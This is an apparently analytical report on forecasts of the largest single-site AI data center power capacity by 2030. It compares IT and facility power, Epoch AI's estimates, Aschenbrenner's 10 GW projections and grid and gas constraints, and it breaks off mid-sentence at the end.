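# Forecasts of the largest single-site AI power capacity by 2030

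## What single-site AI power capacity means and where the record stands

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. Electricity limits how large one can grow, so companies and analysts usually give its size as a power capacity, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). The largest in operation in early December 2026 has about 1.2 GW for its computers. Forecasts for the largest in 2030 range from 1 GW to more than 10 GW. They differ partly because people disagree about turbines, power lines and money, and partly because people use the same unit for quantities that differ by a third or more, or for things that are not single sites.

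A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of energy use, so a site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. One gigawatt is enough to power around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of individual data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and its open database is the main benchmark for the forecasts.

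### One campus, several power figures

A site, or campus, is one or more data center buildings at a single location with a shared local power supply. Epoch AI uses nearly the same definition: buildings near each other under one hardware owner or operator, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. Where a site's boundary is drawn can change the size of the largest site. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and formerly called xAI, has two data centers around Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is about 8 miles (13 km) from the main Colossus 2 building, based on distances in Baxtel's directory page *xAI*. Epoch AI counts them as two sites and puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW. Counting them as one would raise the current record by more than a quarter.

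*IT power* is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. *Facility power* is the capacity of the whole site, which adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the *peak PUE*, short for power usage effectiveness at peak. (Plain PUE, the figure companies usually publish, is an average over some period. It tends to come out slightly lower, since cooling works hardest on hot summer days.) The default values in Epoch AI's *Methodology* are 1.2 for hyperscalers, meaning giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The conversion is a single multiplication:

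- 1 GW of IT power × 1.2 = 1.2 GW of facility power
- 1 GW of IT power × 1.4 = 1.4 GW of facility power

Going the other way, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has only 0.71 to 0.83 GW for its computers.

Company documents sometimes use a still narrower measure. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, gives Colossus 2's size as "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats as the power of the chip servers alone. By June 2026 the phases in the filing came to at least 830 MW. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% for the rest of the IT equipment gives 946 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 1,320 MW of facility power. Colossus 2's capacity on the same date could therefore be given as 0.8, 0.9 or 1.3 GW, depending on the measure.

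*Generating capacity* is the maximum rated output of the power plants built for a site, and it is larger still. Turbines break down and need maintenance, and gas turbines lose output in hot weather, so a plant that must supply the campus without interruption needs spare units. Five 250 MW turbines have a generating capacity of 1,250 MW, but they can reliably serve only 1,000 MW if the site has to keep running when one fails. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that leaves roughly 710 to 830 MW for computers. A press release about the power plant could therefore give a figure more than half a gigawatt above an analyst's estimate of the IT power, and both could be correct.

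Capacity figures also differ in the date they refer to. *Operating capacity* is the power a site can draw today, and *end-state capacity* is the power it will be able to draw once its planned buildout is complete. Large campuses open building by building over several years, and Epoch AI notes that companies do not always make the stages clear when they announce a total. Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, a campus in Indiana that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, had 398 MW of IT power in June 2025 and 910 MW in March 2026, and Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW for 2028. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because hardware sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

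### Supply estimates, demand estimates and announced plans

A *supply estimate* is a forecast of how much power one site could obtain, based on grids, power plants, equipment and construction times. One example is Epoch AI's 2024 range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus by 2030.

A *demand estimate* projects how much power the largest AI training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) would need if present trends continued. The best-known range, from Epoch AI, is 4 to 16 GW for the largest individual runs of 2030. This is not a forecast of how large a campus will be, although people often quote it as one. A single site may be unable to supply that much power, in which case a developer may look for it at several sites.

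An *announced plan* is what a developer says it will build, and its numbers can be tentative. For example, Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that the Stratos project in Utah would use 9 GW when fully built, more than the rest of the state. Its backers say it would start with 1.5 GW, and as of early November 2026 opposition and lawsuits had hindered even the start. Nobody has attached a probability or a firm date to the 9 GW, so it is not quite a forecast, nor is it a measurement.

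The power used by the largest training run can differ from the capacity of the largest site, because one site can hold many jobs and one run can use many sites. Epoch AI records that Anthropic, the coding tool Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run as of August 2026 at a little over 100 MW, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 could draw at the time, though estimates exist for only some models, so the true maximum may be higher. In distributed training, fiber links join data centers so that they can share a run. One of the studies in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* illustrates this with a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The same study predicts that developers will build single campuses of several gigawatts before they resort to distributed training. If so, demand estimates give some indication of how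 large a campus companies will want, but not of whether they can get one that large.

Company totals cover multiple sites, so they are not forecasts for one campus. They cause the most confusion in news coverage, probably because they are the largest numbers. Epoch AI projects that Stargate, the data center program led by OpenAI, will exceed 9 GW by 2029, but that total covers seven US sites, or about 1.3 GW each on average. Only 0.3 GW was in operation in April 2026. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, put SpaceX's target at about 13 GW in 2027 and count 3.6 GW already under construction, across multiple sites.

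"By 2030" can mean by the start or the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record grows by a factor of 2.3 in a year, so a forecast of 4 GW for January 2030 and one of 9 GW for December 2030 could describe the same trend. In this report, "by 2030" means by the end of 2030 unless otherwise noted.

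### Grid connection and on-site generation

A campus can take its electricity from the public grid, from power plants of its own, or from both.

To connect to the grid, a developer applies to the local utility, which studies how the new load would affect its lines and other customers. The whole process of study, approval and construction is called *interconnection*. The campus needs a substation to lower high-voltage power to a level its equipment can use, and often a new transmission line. A gigawatt is also a lot for most regional grids to supply, so the utility may have to strengthen lines far from the campus or secure new power plants, which the developer does not have to run but does have to wait for.

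*On-site generation*, also called "behind-the-meter" power, comes from plants at or beside the campus that supply it directly. These plants currently burn mostly natural gas, which is relatively cheap and available around the clock, and gas plants are fairly quick to build, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Generating on site lets a developer avoid the utility's queue for a grid connection, but the developer must then obtain turbines or engines, a pipeline large enough to feed them, an air permit for the exhaust, and spare units or batteries to cover failures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers new power generation the key technological barrier to 5 GW clusters in the United States, and on-site plants the most viable way to overcome it.

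Most large sites seem to end up with both grid and on-site power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas plant and then join the grid to grow. Epoch AI's researchers expect nearly every data center to get a grid connection at some point. The biggest proposed sites may be exceptions. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), a survey of projects announced in the first half of 2026, found that the largest still featured fully off-grid generation, even as combinations of grid and on-site power became more common overall.

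Colossus 2 uses both on-site generation and grid power, and it can be hard to say how much each contributes. To get power quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there, according to Epoch AI, and added a large battery facility. In late November 2026, Musk said that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, would bring almost 1 GW more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had given no megawatt figure at that point, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. TVA has since announced the connection, according to a Chinese report of 2 December, IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026). The link's existence therefore seems settled, but Musk's statement is still the only basis for its size. According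 to the same report, SpaceX plans to keep a dedicated gas plant as the main source while the grid's share rises.

### The record in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 MW of operating IT power against 946 MW for Colossus 2 and 824 MW for Abilene. Colossus 2 took first place less than a month later, and the newer version of Epoch AI's database lists it at 1,246 MW, with the other two unchanged. The facility figures in the table are the December estimates multiplied by the default peak PUE (1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for the other two).

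| Site | Owner | IT power, 6 November (MW) | IT power, early December (MW) | Facility power, early December (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,246 | about 1,740 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,037 | about 1,240 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 824 | about 1,150 |

The gaps between neighbouring sites in this ranking are smaller than the errors in the estimates. Epoch AI reckons that about one in five of its estimates misses the real IT power by more than a factor of 1.4, so New Carlisle's 91 MW lead in November may not have been real. Colossus 2's lead is wider, and the estimates for its earlier phases rest partly on chip counts from SpaceX's own filing, which Epoch AI considers better evidence than counting cooling units from above. Other trackers also disagree about the order. Data Center Richness'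 *Data Centers 2026* points out that New Carlisle, the first campus to reach 1 GW by Epoch AI's timeline, came only fourth in a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

"Largest" also means largest known. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites are American. A larger unreported campus is possible, but I think it's unlikely because a gigawatt of chips needs rows of cooling equipment that satellites can see.

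Which campus first reached a gigawatt depends on whether you count facility power or IT power. In March 2026, New Carlisle had about 1.1 GW of facility power but only 910 MW of IT power, and its IT power did not pass 1 GW until the autumn. The order changes again when sites are ranked by computing capacity, usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.48 million, Abilene at 1.02 million and New Carlisle at 0.82 million. New Carlisle falls to third because Amazon's chips there deliver less computing per megawatt.

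The record may soon be broken. According to 钛媒体's Chinese news brief *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, Musk said on 6 December that Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days, which would take it to roughly 2.5 GW. That is over 60% more than the 1,531 MW that Epoch AI had projected for the site in early 2027, but for now it is only an announced plan. A 10 GW campus would be eight times as large as the 1,246 MW in operation if the 10 GW is IT power, and not quite six times as large if it is facility power.

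## Essay and investor claims of 10 gigawatts or more

The best-known forecast of a 10 GW cluster comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", he projects that the largest training cluster will need about 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. His main argument is that AI might soon match and then overtake human researchers, and that the computing needed for this would require an enormous industrial effort.

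### The table of training clusters

A training cluster is a large set of chips that work together to train AI models. Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, and assumes that the computing used for training keeps growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or ten every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
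|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| about 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| about 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| about 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| about 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

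The arithmetic for the 2028 row is:

- 6 years × 0.5 orders of magnitude = 3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000
- 10,000 H100-equivalents × 1,000 = 10 million H100-equivalents
- 10 million H100-equivalents × 1 kW = 10 GW

The 1 kW in the last step is Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb. An H100 chip draws 700 watts by itself, and he cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts including its share of cooling, networking and storage. He uses a round 1 kW, noting that some efficiency gains are still to come. Because this figure includes cooling, the gigawatts in the table are facility power.

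Aschenbrenner keeps the 1 kW constant through 2030, so power grows as fast as computing. This greatly affects the later rows. If chips became 40% more efficient each year from 2026 on, the same computing would need about 5 GW in 2028 and 26 GW in 2030. He argues that companies would use an unexpected efficiency gain to do more computing with the same power. That makes sense for a company short of power, but less so for one short of money, because it would have to buy more chips.

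The table is a demand estimate. Aschenbrenner calls the numbers rough, and he thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for human-level AI, so his predictions about AI don't depend on anyone building the 100 GW cluster. But he also says the industry is "headed to" trillion-dollar clusters by the end of the decade, which is a stronger claim than saying what would happen if a trend continued.

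It is also unclear whether "cluster" means one site. Aschenbrenner's examples of gigawatt projects, a campus Amazon had bought next to a nuclear plant and a rumored cluster in Kuwait, are both single locations. For larger clusters, he says in a footnote that a key uncertainty is how widely companies can distribute training, and that finding the power across 100 locations would be a lot easier than finding it in one. A 100 GW cluster spread over 100 sites would need 1 GW at each, and sites of that size already exist. The 2030 row is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for the largest single site.

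### The case for natural gas

Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint on supply, since US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. His solution was natural gas. He calculated that a 10 GW cluster would take only a few percent of US gas production, and he called even 100 GW "surprisingly doable". The case in Situational Awareness has four parts:

- **Gas.** The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. That could supply just under 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat from their gas turbines.
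- **Wells.** A 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing around 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could finish in ten months. The Marcellus had 40 rigs at the time and had had about 80 in 2019.
- **Plants.** Gas plants cost a little under $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion.
- **Time.** A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, and simpler generators take less.

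By his own figures, 1,200 wells are too few for 100 GW. They would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day, enough for 50 GW with ordinary generators or 83 GW with combined-cycle plants, so 100 GW would take between 1,440 and 2,400 wells. He also says that two new wells a month would replace the gas used up, but his figure of 20 billion cubic feet per well over its lifetime implies more than 20 a month. Neither error weakens the argument much, because 40 rigs could drill 2,400 wells in 20 months and the United States has enough gas.

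Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker on how gas in the ground becomes electricity at a campus. He acknowledges that building enough generators and turbines would be harder than drilling, but he gives only their cost and a construction time. He doesn't work out how many turbines manufacturers could deliver, and a developer needs a permit and a place in the order queue before the two years of construction can start. His figures are also national. At the yields above, a 10 GW campus would burn 1.4 to 2.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 4 to 7% of the output of the Marcellus and Utica fields, and pipelines would have to bring all of it to one place.

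Aschenbrenner considered the remaining barriers "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments by governments and technology companies, along with slow permitting, utility regulation and environmental review. He warned that these barriers would drive the most important data centers to Middle Eastern autocracies. A determined government could perhaps remove them, but a forecast for 2030 has to allow for the time that would take.

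### How the table compares with real sites

The 2026 row has held up well. December 2026 is four and a third years after GPT-4 finished training, so Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1.5 GW. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the current record holder, has 1.48 million H100-equivalents and about 1.7 GW of facility power. The rule of 1 kW per H100-equivalent was also close. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kW and Abilene about 1.1 kW, though New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, needs 1.5 kW.

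However, this matches only the size of a site, whereas Aschenbrenner was extrapolating the growth of training. Companies have built gigawatt sites, but the largest publicly known training run still needs only a fraction of a gigawatt. Aschenbrenner did not predict a 1 GW run, though, because he expected a cluster to also handle experiments, failed runs and other models.

The table also looked too high a year earlier because it was compared with training clusters rather than whole sites. In June 2025, a forum user checked the essay against public data and found that total investment and chip production were on schedule but the largest clusters were behind. The largest known clusters, at xAI and Meta, had about 100,000 chips and drew roughly 150 MW each, while the table implied about 300 MW. The user attributed the lag to networking, cooling and the difficulty of delivering so much power to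 one place. But New Carlisle already had about 400 MW of IT power that month, so the largest site was ahead of the table.

Aschenbrenner's growth rate is less reliable than the accuracy of his 2026 forecast suggests. Another forum user estimated in 2025 that the largest training systems had 22 MW in 2022 and 150 MW in 2024, and would have 900 MW in 2026, including cooling. That is roughly sixfold growth every two years, compared with Aschenbrenner's tenfold. His starting figure was too low and his growth rate too high, and the two errors happened to cancel out around 2026. Sixfold growth from 900 MW would give about 5 GW in 2028 and 32 GW in 2030.

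Neither of the two largest sites is on course to reach 10 GW in 2028. Epoch AI projects about 2.3 GW of facility power at New Carlisle that year, and Colossus 2 would have about 3.5 GW if it doubles as Musk says it will. OpenAI has an agreement for up to roughly 8 GW of computing capacity at a single complex in Ohio, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that only 800 MW is expected by 2028.

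The 2030 row has a problem with money, too. In 2024, a 150 MW cluster cost about $4 billion, and one forum user pointed out that $1 trillion would buy only about 37 GW at that price:

- $1 trillion ÷ $4 billion × 150 MW = 37.5 GW

The user imagined this as seven 5 GW data centers, provided companies could train one model across all seven. The same user found 100 GW reasonable if it included the data centers that serve customers and the clusters of competing companies.

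Aschenbrenner gets more gigawatts for his trillion dollars because he assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year while computing per watt stays the same, so each gigawatt of chips gets cheaper. If chips improve on both measures, as new generations usually do, a trillion dollars still buys the computing in his table, but that computing needs fewer gigawatts.

### A national project at one site

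In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study from Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) consider how large a cluster could be if the US government pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of the economy on computing as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. Today that would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They were not predicting that this would happen.

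Berg and Ho use Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI computing to estimate that such a project could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They put the facility power at 7.4 GW, all at one site. They chose a centralized run because it is the worst case for power supply.

Berg and Ho describe two ways the government could get the electricity. It could concentrate in one place the 8.8 GW of new gas capacity that US developers had added since 2021 to their plans for 2027. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, could speed up the work. Alternatively, the government could requisition power from existing plants near one of the big campuses already planned, at Abilene or at Homer City in Pennsylvania. They conclude that the government could supply 7.4 GW, and possibly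 much more, without power becoming the bottleneck.

I doubt the estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 GW. That is 0.27 kW each, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 needs, because the estimate assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year. At Aschenbrenner's 1 kW each, they would need 27 GW. Chips installed in 2027 should be more efficient than those in Colossus 2 now, but probably not four times more efficient, so the pool would likely need well over 10 GW. The 8.8 GW of gas capacity would then be far too little. Even at 7.4 GW, only 16% of that capacity would be spare.

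The study also offers little support for a private 10 GW campus on a similar schedule. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch AI research finding that power plants larger than 3 GW have historically taken around five years to build. They expect a government to be faster because it can jump the queue and requisition plants, which a company cannot do.

### The Nvidia and OpenAI agreement

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The 10 GW was a cumulative total for one customer, not the planned capacity of a single campus. OpenAI (2025) referred to 10 GW of "AI datacenters", and an Nvidia blog post referred to "multi-gigawatt data centers", both in the plural. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, starting in the second half of 2026.

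A professional forecaster mistook OpenAI's 10 GW total for a single cluster and predicted that it would be operating around 2027 or 2028. Another forum user replied that there was no such cluster, because the investment depended on the total across all of OpenAI's data centers, most of which would not be for training frontier models. The forecaster withdrew the prediction and said he had been confused.

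The user who corrected him thought OpenAI's building plans were evidence against very large sites. OpenAI was announcing several smaller campuses, and the user argued that a company intending to train a model with 5 GW would want bigger ones, which would leave it free to use unusual training methods. The user therefore expected the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 to have about 2 GW. Colossus 2 would exceed that in early 2027 if it doubles on schedule, though not necessarily as one training system.

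*NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the $100 billion letter of intent had become a $30 billion equity stake by early 2026. The Ohio project is under a separate agreement that, unlike the 2025 one, covers a single complex.

### What other investors' figures count

The Information reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs project 100 GW or more of AI computing in the United States by 2030. The last row of Aschenbrenner's table has the same number, but the banks' figure covers every AI data center in the country, so their forecasts need not assume any unusually large site. The Information also warns that many of the multi-gigawatt sites in the news will not reach full power for years.

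Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has given even larger numbers for individual companies. He was Dwarkesh Patel's guest in August 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (许) reports that he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 50 GW each by 2028. These company-wide totals include capacity that others build and rent out. Reaching 50 GW would take about 30 to 40 sites the size of Colossus 2, depending on whether he means facility power or IT power.

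In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the market commentator Shayne Heffernan (2026) comes closer to a single-site claim. He wrote in October that the leading AI system of 2030 would need 9 GW, just short of 10 GW. He based this on growth in training compute and the power it uses, so it is another demand estimate.

Stock Alarm, a company that sells tools to investors, reviewed Aschenbrenner's predictions and called his 10 GW cluster for 2028 "visibly under construction". This confuses the capacity a site is operating with the capacity it will have when finished.

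Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invested in data center operators, memory chipmakers and power suppliers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). He therefore has a financial interest in a large buildout, which is a reason to treat his newer forecasts with more caution. The fund lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026, but the loss is weak evidence against his power figures because borrowed money and failed hedges made it much worse.

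*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner made this prediction in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026. The letter also forecasts the price of computing, which bears on site size but is not a capacity forecast. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that the fund expects computing to rent by 2029 for as much as $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, compared with the $1.66 the market expects. At $26, a gigawatt of computing in constant use would earn about $228 billion a year, compared with about $15 billion at the market's price.

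If Aschenbrenner is right, the cost of electricity would hardly matter and developers would have a strong incentive to build the largest campus they could, but they would still have to wait for turbines and grid connections. He also expects robots to start taking over data center construction in 2028. That might shorten some of the work, but it would leave less than three years to build a 10 GW campus before the end of 2030.

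## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of one to five gigawatts

In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of what might stop AI training compute from growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI looked at power, chip production, training data and unavoidable delays within a training run, and concluded that power would probably run short first. It estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030.

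The one to five gigawatts are facility power, since the study's power figure for each chip includes cooling and power distribution. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, a 5 GW campus would have about 3.6 to 4.2 GW of IT power. The estimate covers only the United States, although Epoch AI noted that developers might prefer a country such as the United Arab Emirates, where friendlier regulation makes it easier to secure power. The study assessed what is technically feasible, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

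### How much power the trend would require

Before looking at supply, Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030 if the trend continued. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Epoch multiplied an H100's 700 watts by 1.96 to include the rest of the computing hardware and by 1.2 to include cooling and power distribution. This gives roughly 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 MW for the cluster.

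At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much computing as Llama 3.1 405B. Power would grow far less, because Epoch AI expected runs to become 24 times more power-efficient:

- **Better chips (4×).** The energy efficiency of training chips had improved by about 28% a year since 2010.
- **8-bit arithmetic (2×).** Meta had used 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit ones.
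- **Longer runs (3×).** Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. A run that takes three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment.

The result is 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24, or 5.6 GW, which the study rounds to 6 GW.

Newer data widen the range for this figure but do not shift it much. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving by 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% for a broader set. It also expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year, because developers want to adopt new methods quickly. With those rates and the same gain from 8-bit arithmetic, the factor of 24 becomes 14 to 45, and the requirement becomes 3 to 9.5 GW. Epoch AI's allowance for overhead has hardly changed, from about 2.35 times a chip's rated power in 2024 to 2.5 times now.

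The top of the supply range is therefore slightly below the power needed. Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW campus could keep up with the trend only if the training run lasted more than 300 days, although elsewhere in the study it assumed runs of two to nine months. It proposed making up the shortfall with distributed training, which it estimated could draw on 2 to 45 GW across many sites.

### Power plants beside the campus

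Hardly any single customer had ever used power on this scale. The largest industrial loads Epoch AI found, such as an Australian smelter that draws 850 MW, were about a gigawatt. The closest example of a multi-gigawatt load was a pumped-storage station in Virginia, which probably draws around 3 GW when pumping water uphill.

An existing power plant next door could supply such a load. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania, but two utilities were trying to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. At least 27 US plants were larger than 2.5 GW, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam in Washington State, but much of their output was probably already committed under long-term contracts. An expert also told Epoch AI that the US had little spare capacity.

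Epoch AI found only two power plants above 3 GW built since 2000. One of them, the West County Energy Center in Florida, took a little over five years from its construction permit in March 2006 to the completion of its third unit in July 2011. Epoch AI therefore concluded that no power station already planned in the United States was likely to serve an on-site data center of more than 3 GW by 2030.

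The 3 GW figure covers only stations planned by August 2024, so it is not a limit on on-site generation. According to a note to the study, a determined developer might build a larger station. On West County's schedule, a developer with a permit in August 2025 could have finished by the end of 2030. A plant with several units can also start supplying a campus before the last unit is ready.

Many developers have since turned to on-site plants. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed deals for over 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in part of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid gas turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Each of these named projects is below 3 GW, so none contradicts the study's conclusion. The much larger gas plants proposed for a campus in Ohio would contradict it if enough of them were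 running by 2030.

The five-year construction time has been a less reliable guide to how fast a campus can grow. According to Epoch AI's dataset on the largest sites, Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in early September 2025. Fifteen months later, it has about 1.7 GW of facility power. Much of that came from gas turbines that xAI could add a few at a time, whereas West County is a conventional power station. Adding turbines this way may get harder as a site approaches 5 GW, since they all need gas, permits and crews in the same place.

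The study also treats on-site plants and the grid as alternatives, but real campuses combine them. If Musk's figure is right, Colossus 2's new grid link supplies almost 1 GW on top of what its turbines produce. A campus with 3 GW from its own plants and 2 GW from the grid would reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range.

### Northern Virginia as a ceiling for one locality

For the grid route, Epoch AI looked at how much power data centers already used within one area. Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the country, had nearly 300 data centers with 5 GW of peak capacity. Dominion, the main utility there, expected its data center load to quadruple in 15 years, which implies growth of about 10% a year. At that rate, the region would reach about 9 GW in six years, which the study gives as "around 10 GW".

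The study's outer limit was 10 GW. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any one locality could supply more than that for training, because a single project would then use about as much power as all the data centers in Northern Virginia combined.

The 10 GW depends on which growth rate one chooses. The study itself quotes several, and all but the lowest lead to a higher ceiling:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Northern Virginia in 2030, from 5 GW in 2024 |
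|---|---|---|
| 10% | Dominion's load over 15 years | about 9 GW |
| 15% | Dominion's plan to double capacity from 2023 to 2028 | about 12 GW |
| 17% | NOVEC, a smaller local utility | about 13 GW |
| 24% | Dominion's actual growth from 2017 to 2023 | about 18 GW |

Epoch AI considered Dominion's shorter-term plan more relevant to 2030 in its national estimate, but used the 15-year rate here.

A bigger problem is that the hub's growth is weak evidence about a single campus, because it reflects how quickly utilities can connect many customers to an already crowded network. A developer elsewhere might get much less power from a weaker grid, or more by building its own plants. The Northern Virginia figures don't rule out the second possibility, although the study applied the 10 GW limit to on-site plants too.

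Getting power in Northern Virginia has since become harder. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years there. A developer that applied in late 2024 and waited that long would not get power until late 2031. The three largest AI campuses now operating are elsewhere, in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas. The 10 GW ceiling may still be right, but the evidence for it was an analogy with Northern Virginia, where developers are unlikely to build the largest campus.

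### The NextEra chief's remark

Epoch AI also relied on a remark by John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra Energy, the largest US utility company. In June 2024, Ketchum said technology companies had asked NextEra to show them sites that could accommodate 5 GW, about as much as the city of Miami uses. Finding a 5 GW site would take some work, he said, but some places could fit 1 GW. His interview with Bloomberg appears in EnergyNow's *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities* (2024).

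The remark is decent evidence for 1 GW, since NextEra develops power projects across the country and would know where there is room. It is weaker evidence for a limit at 5 GW. Ketchum said only that such a site would be difficult to find, and he had in mind a mix of wind, solar, batteries and a grid connection. He dismissed gas plants as twice the price and too slow to connect, and said their pipelines were hard to build. NextEra is one of the world's largest wind and solar developers, so he had a commercial reason to prefer them. The large campuses companies have built or planned since then rely heavily on gas.

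NextEra's plans have moved toward the upper end of the range. By April 2026, Ketchum was saying that projects of 200 to 300 MW were no longer enough for the big data center companies, and NextEra was concentrating on hubs of 2 to 5 GW, according to Energy Central's *NextEra contracted 4 GW of new generation projects in Q1*. In McKinsey's *‘A technology company that delivers electricity’*, he describes campuses that start with 500 or 1,000 acres and grow to 5,000, at about a gigawatt per 1,000 acres. At that density, a 5 GW campus would cover about 20 square kilometers.

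But NextEra's targets suggest that few of these hubs will be that large soon. Oladimeji (2026) reported that in January 2026 NextEra was developing 20 hubs and aiming for 15 GW of new generation for them by 2035. That averages 750 MW per hub, or 375 MW if the number of hubs doubles as NextEra expects. Some hubs will get more than the average, and hubs can buy power from other suppliers, but the target gives little reason to expect a 5 GW hub from NextEra by 2030.

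### The 5 GW Stargate plan and OpenAI's pitch

The 5 GW figure came from a March 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a $100 billion supercomputer campus called Stargate. The campus would launch in 2028, expand over two more years, and might need as much as 5 GW by the end. Data Center Dynamics noted that the project was in its early stages and that the companies were looking at nuclear power among other sources. The Decoder attributed the report to people who had taken part in confidential talks. The top of Epoch AI's range was therefore the highest figure from a leaked discussion of a project that had no site or agreed power supply.

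OpenAI took the idea to the US government a month after Epoch AI published its estimate. Following a White House meeting in September 2024, it gave US officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in various states. OpenAI later attached the document to a letter to a federal agency, and Data Center Dynamics reported its details of a single site:

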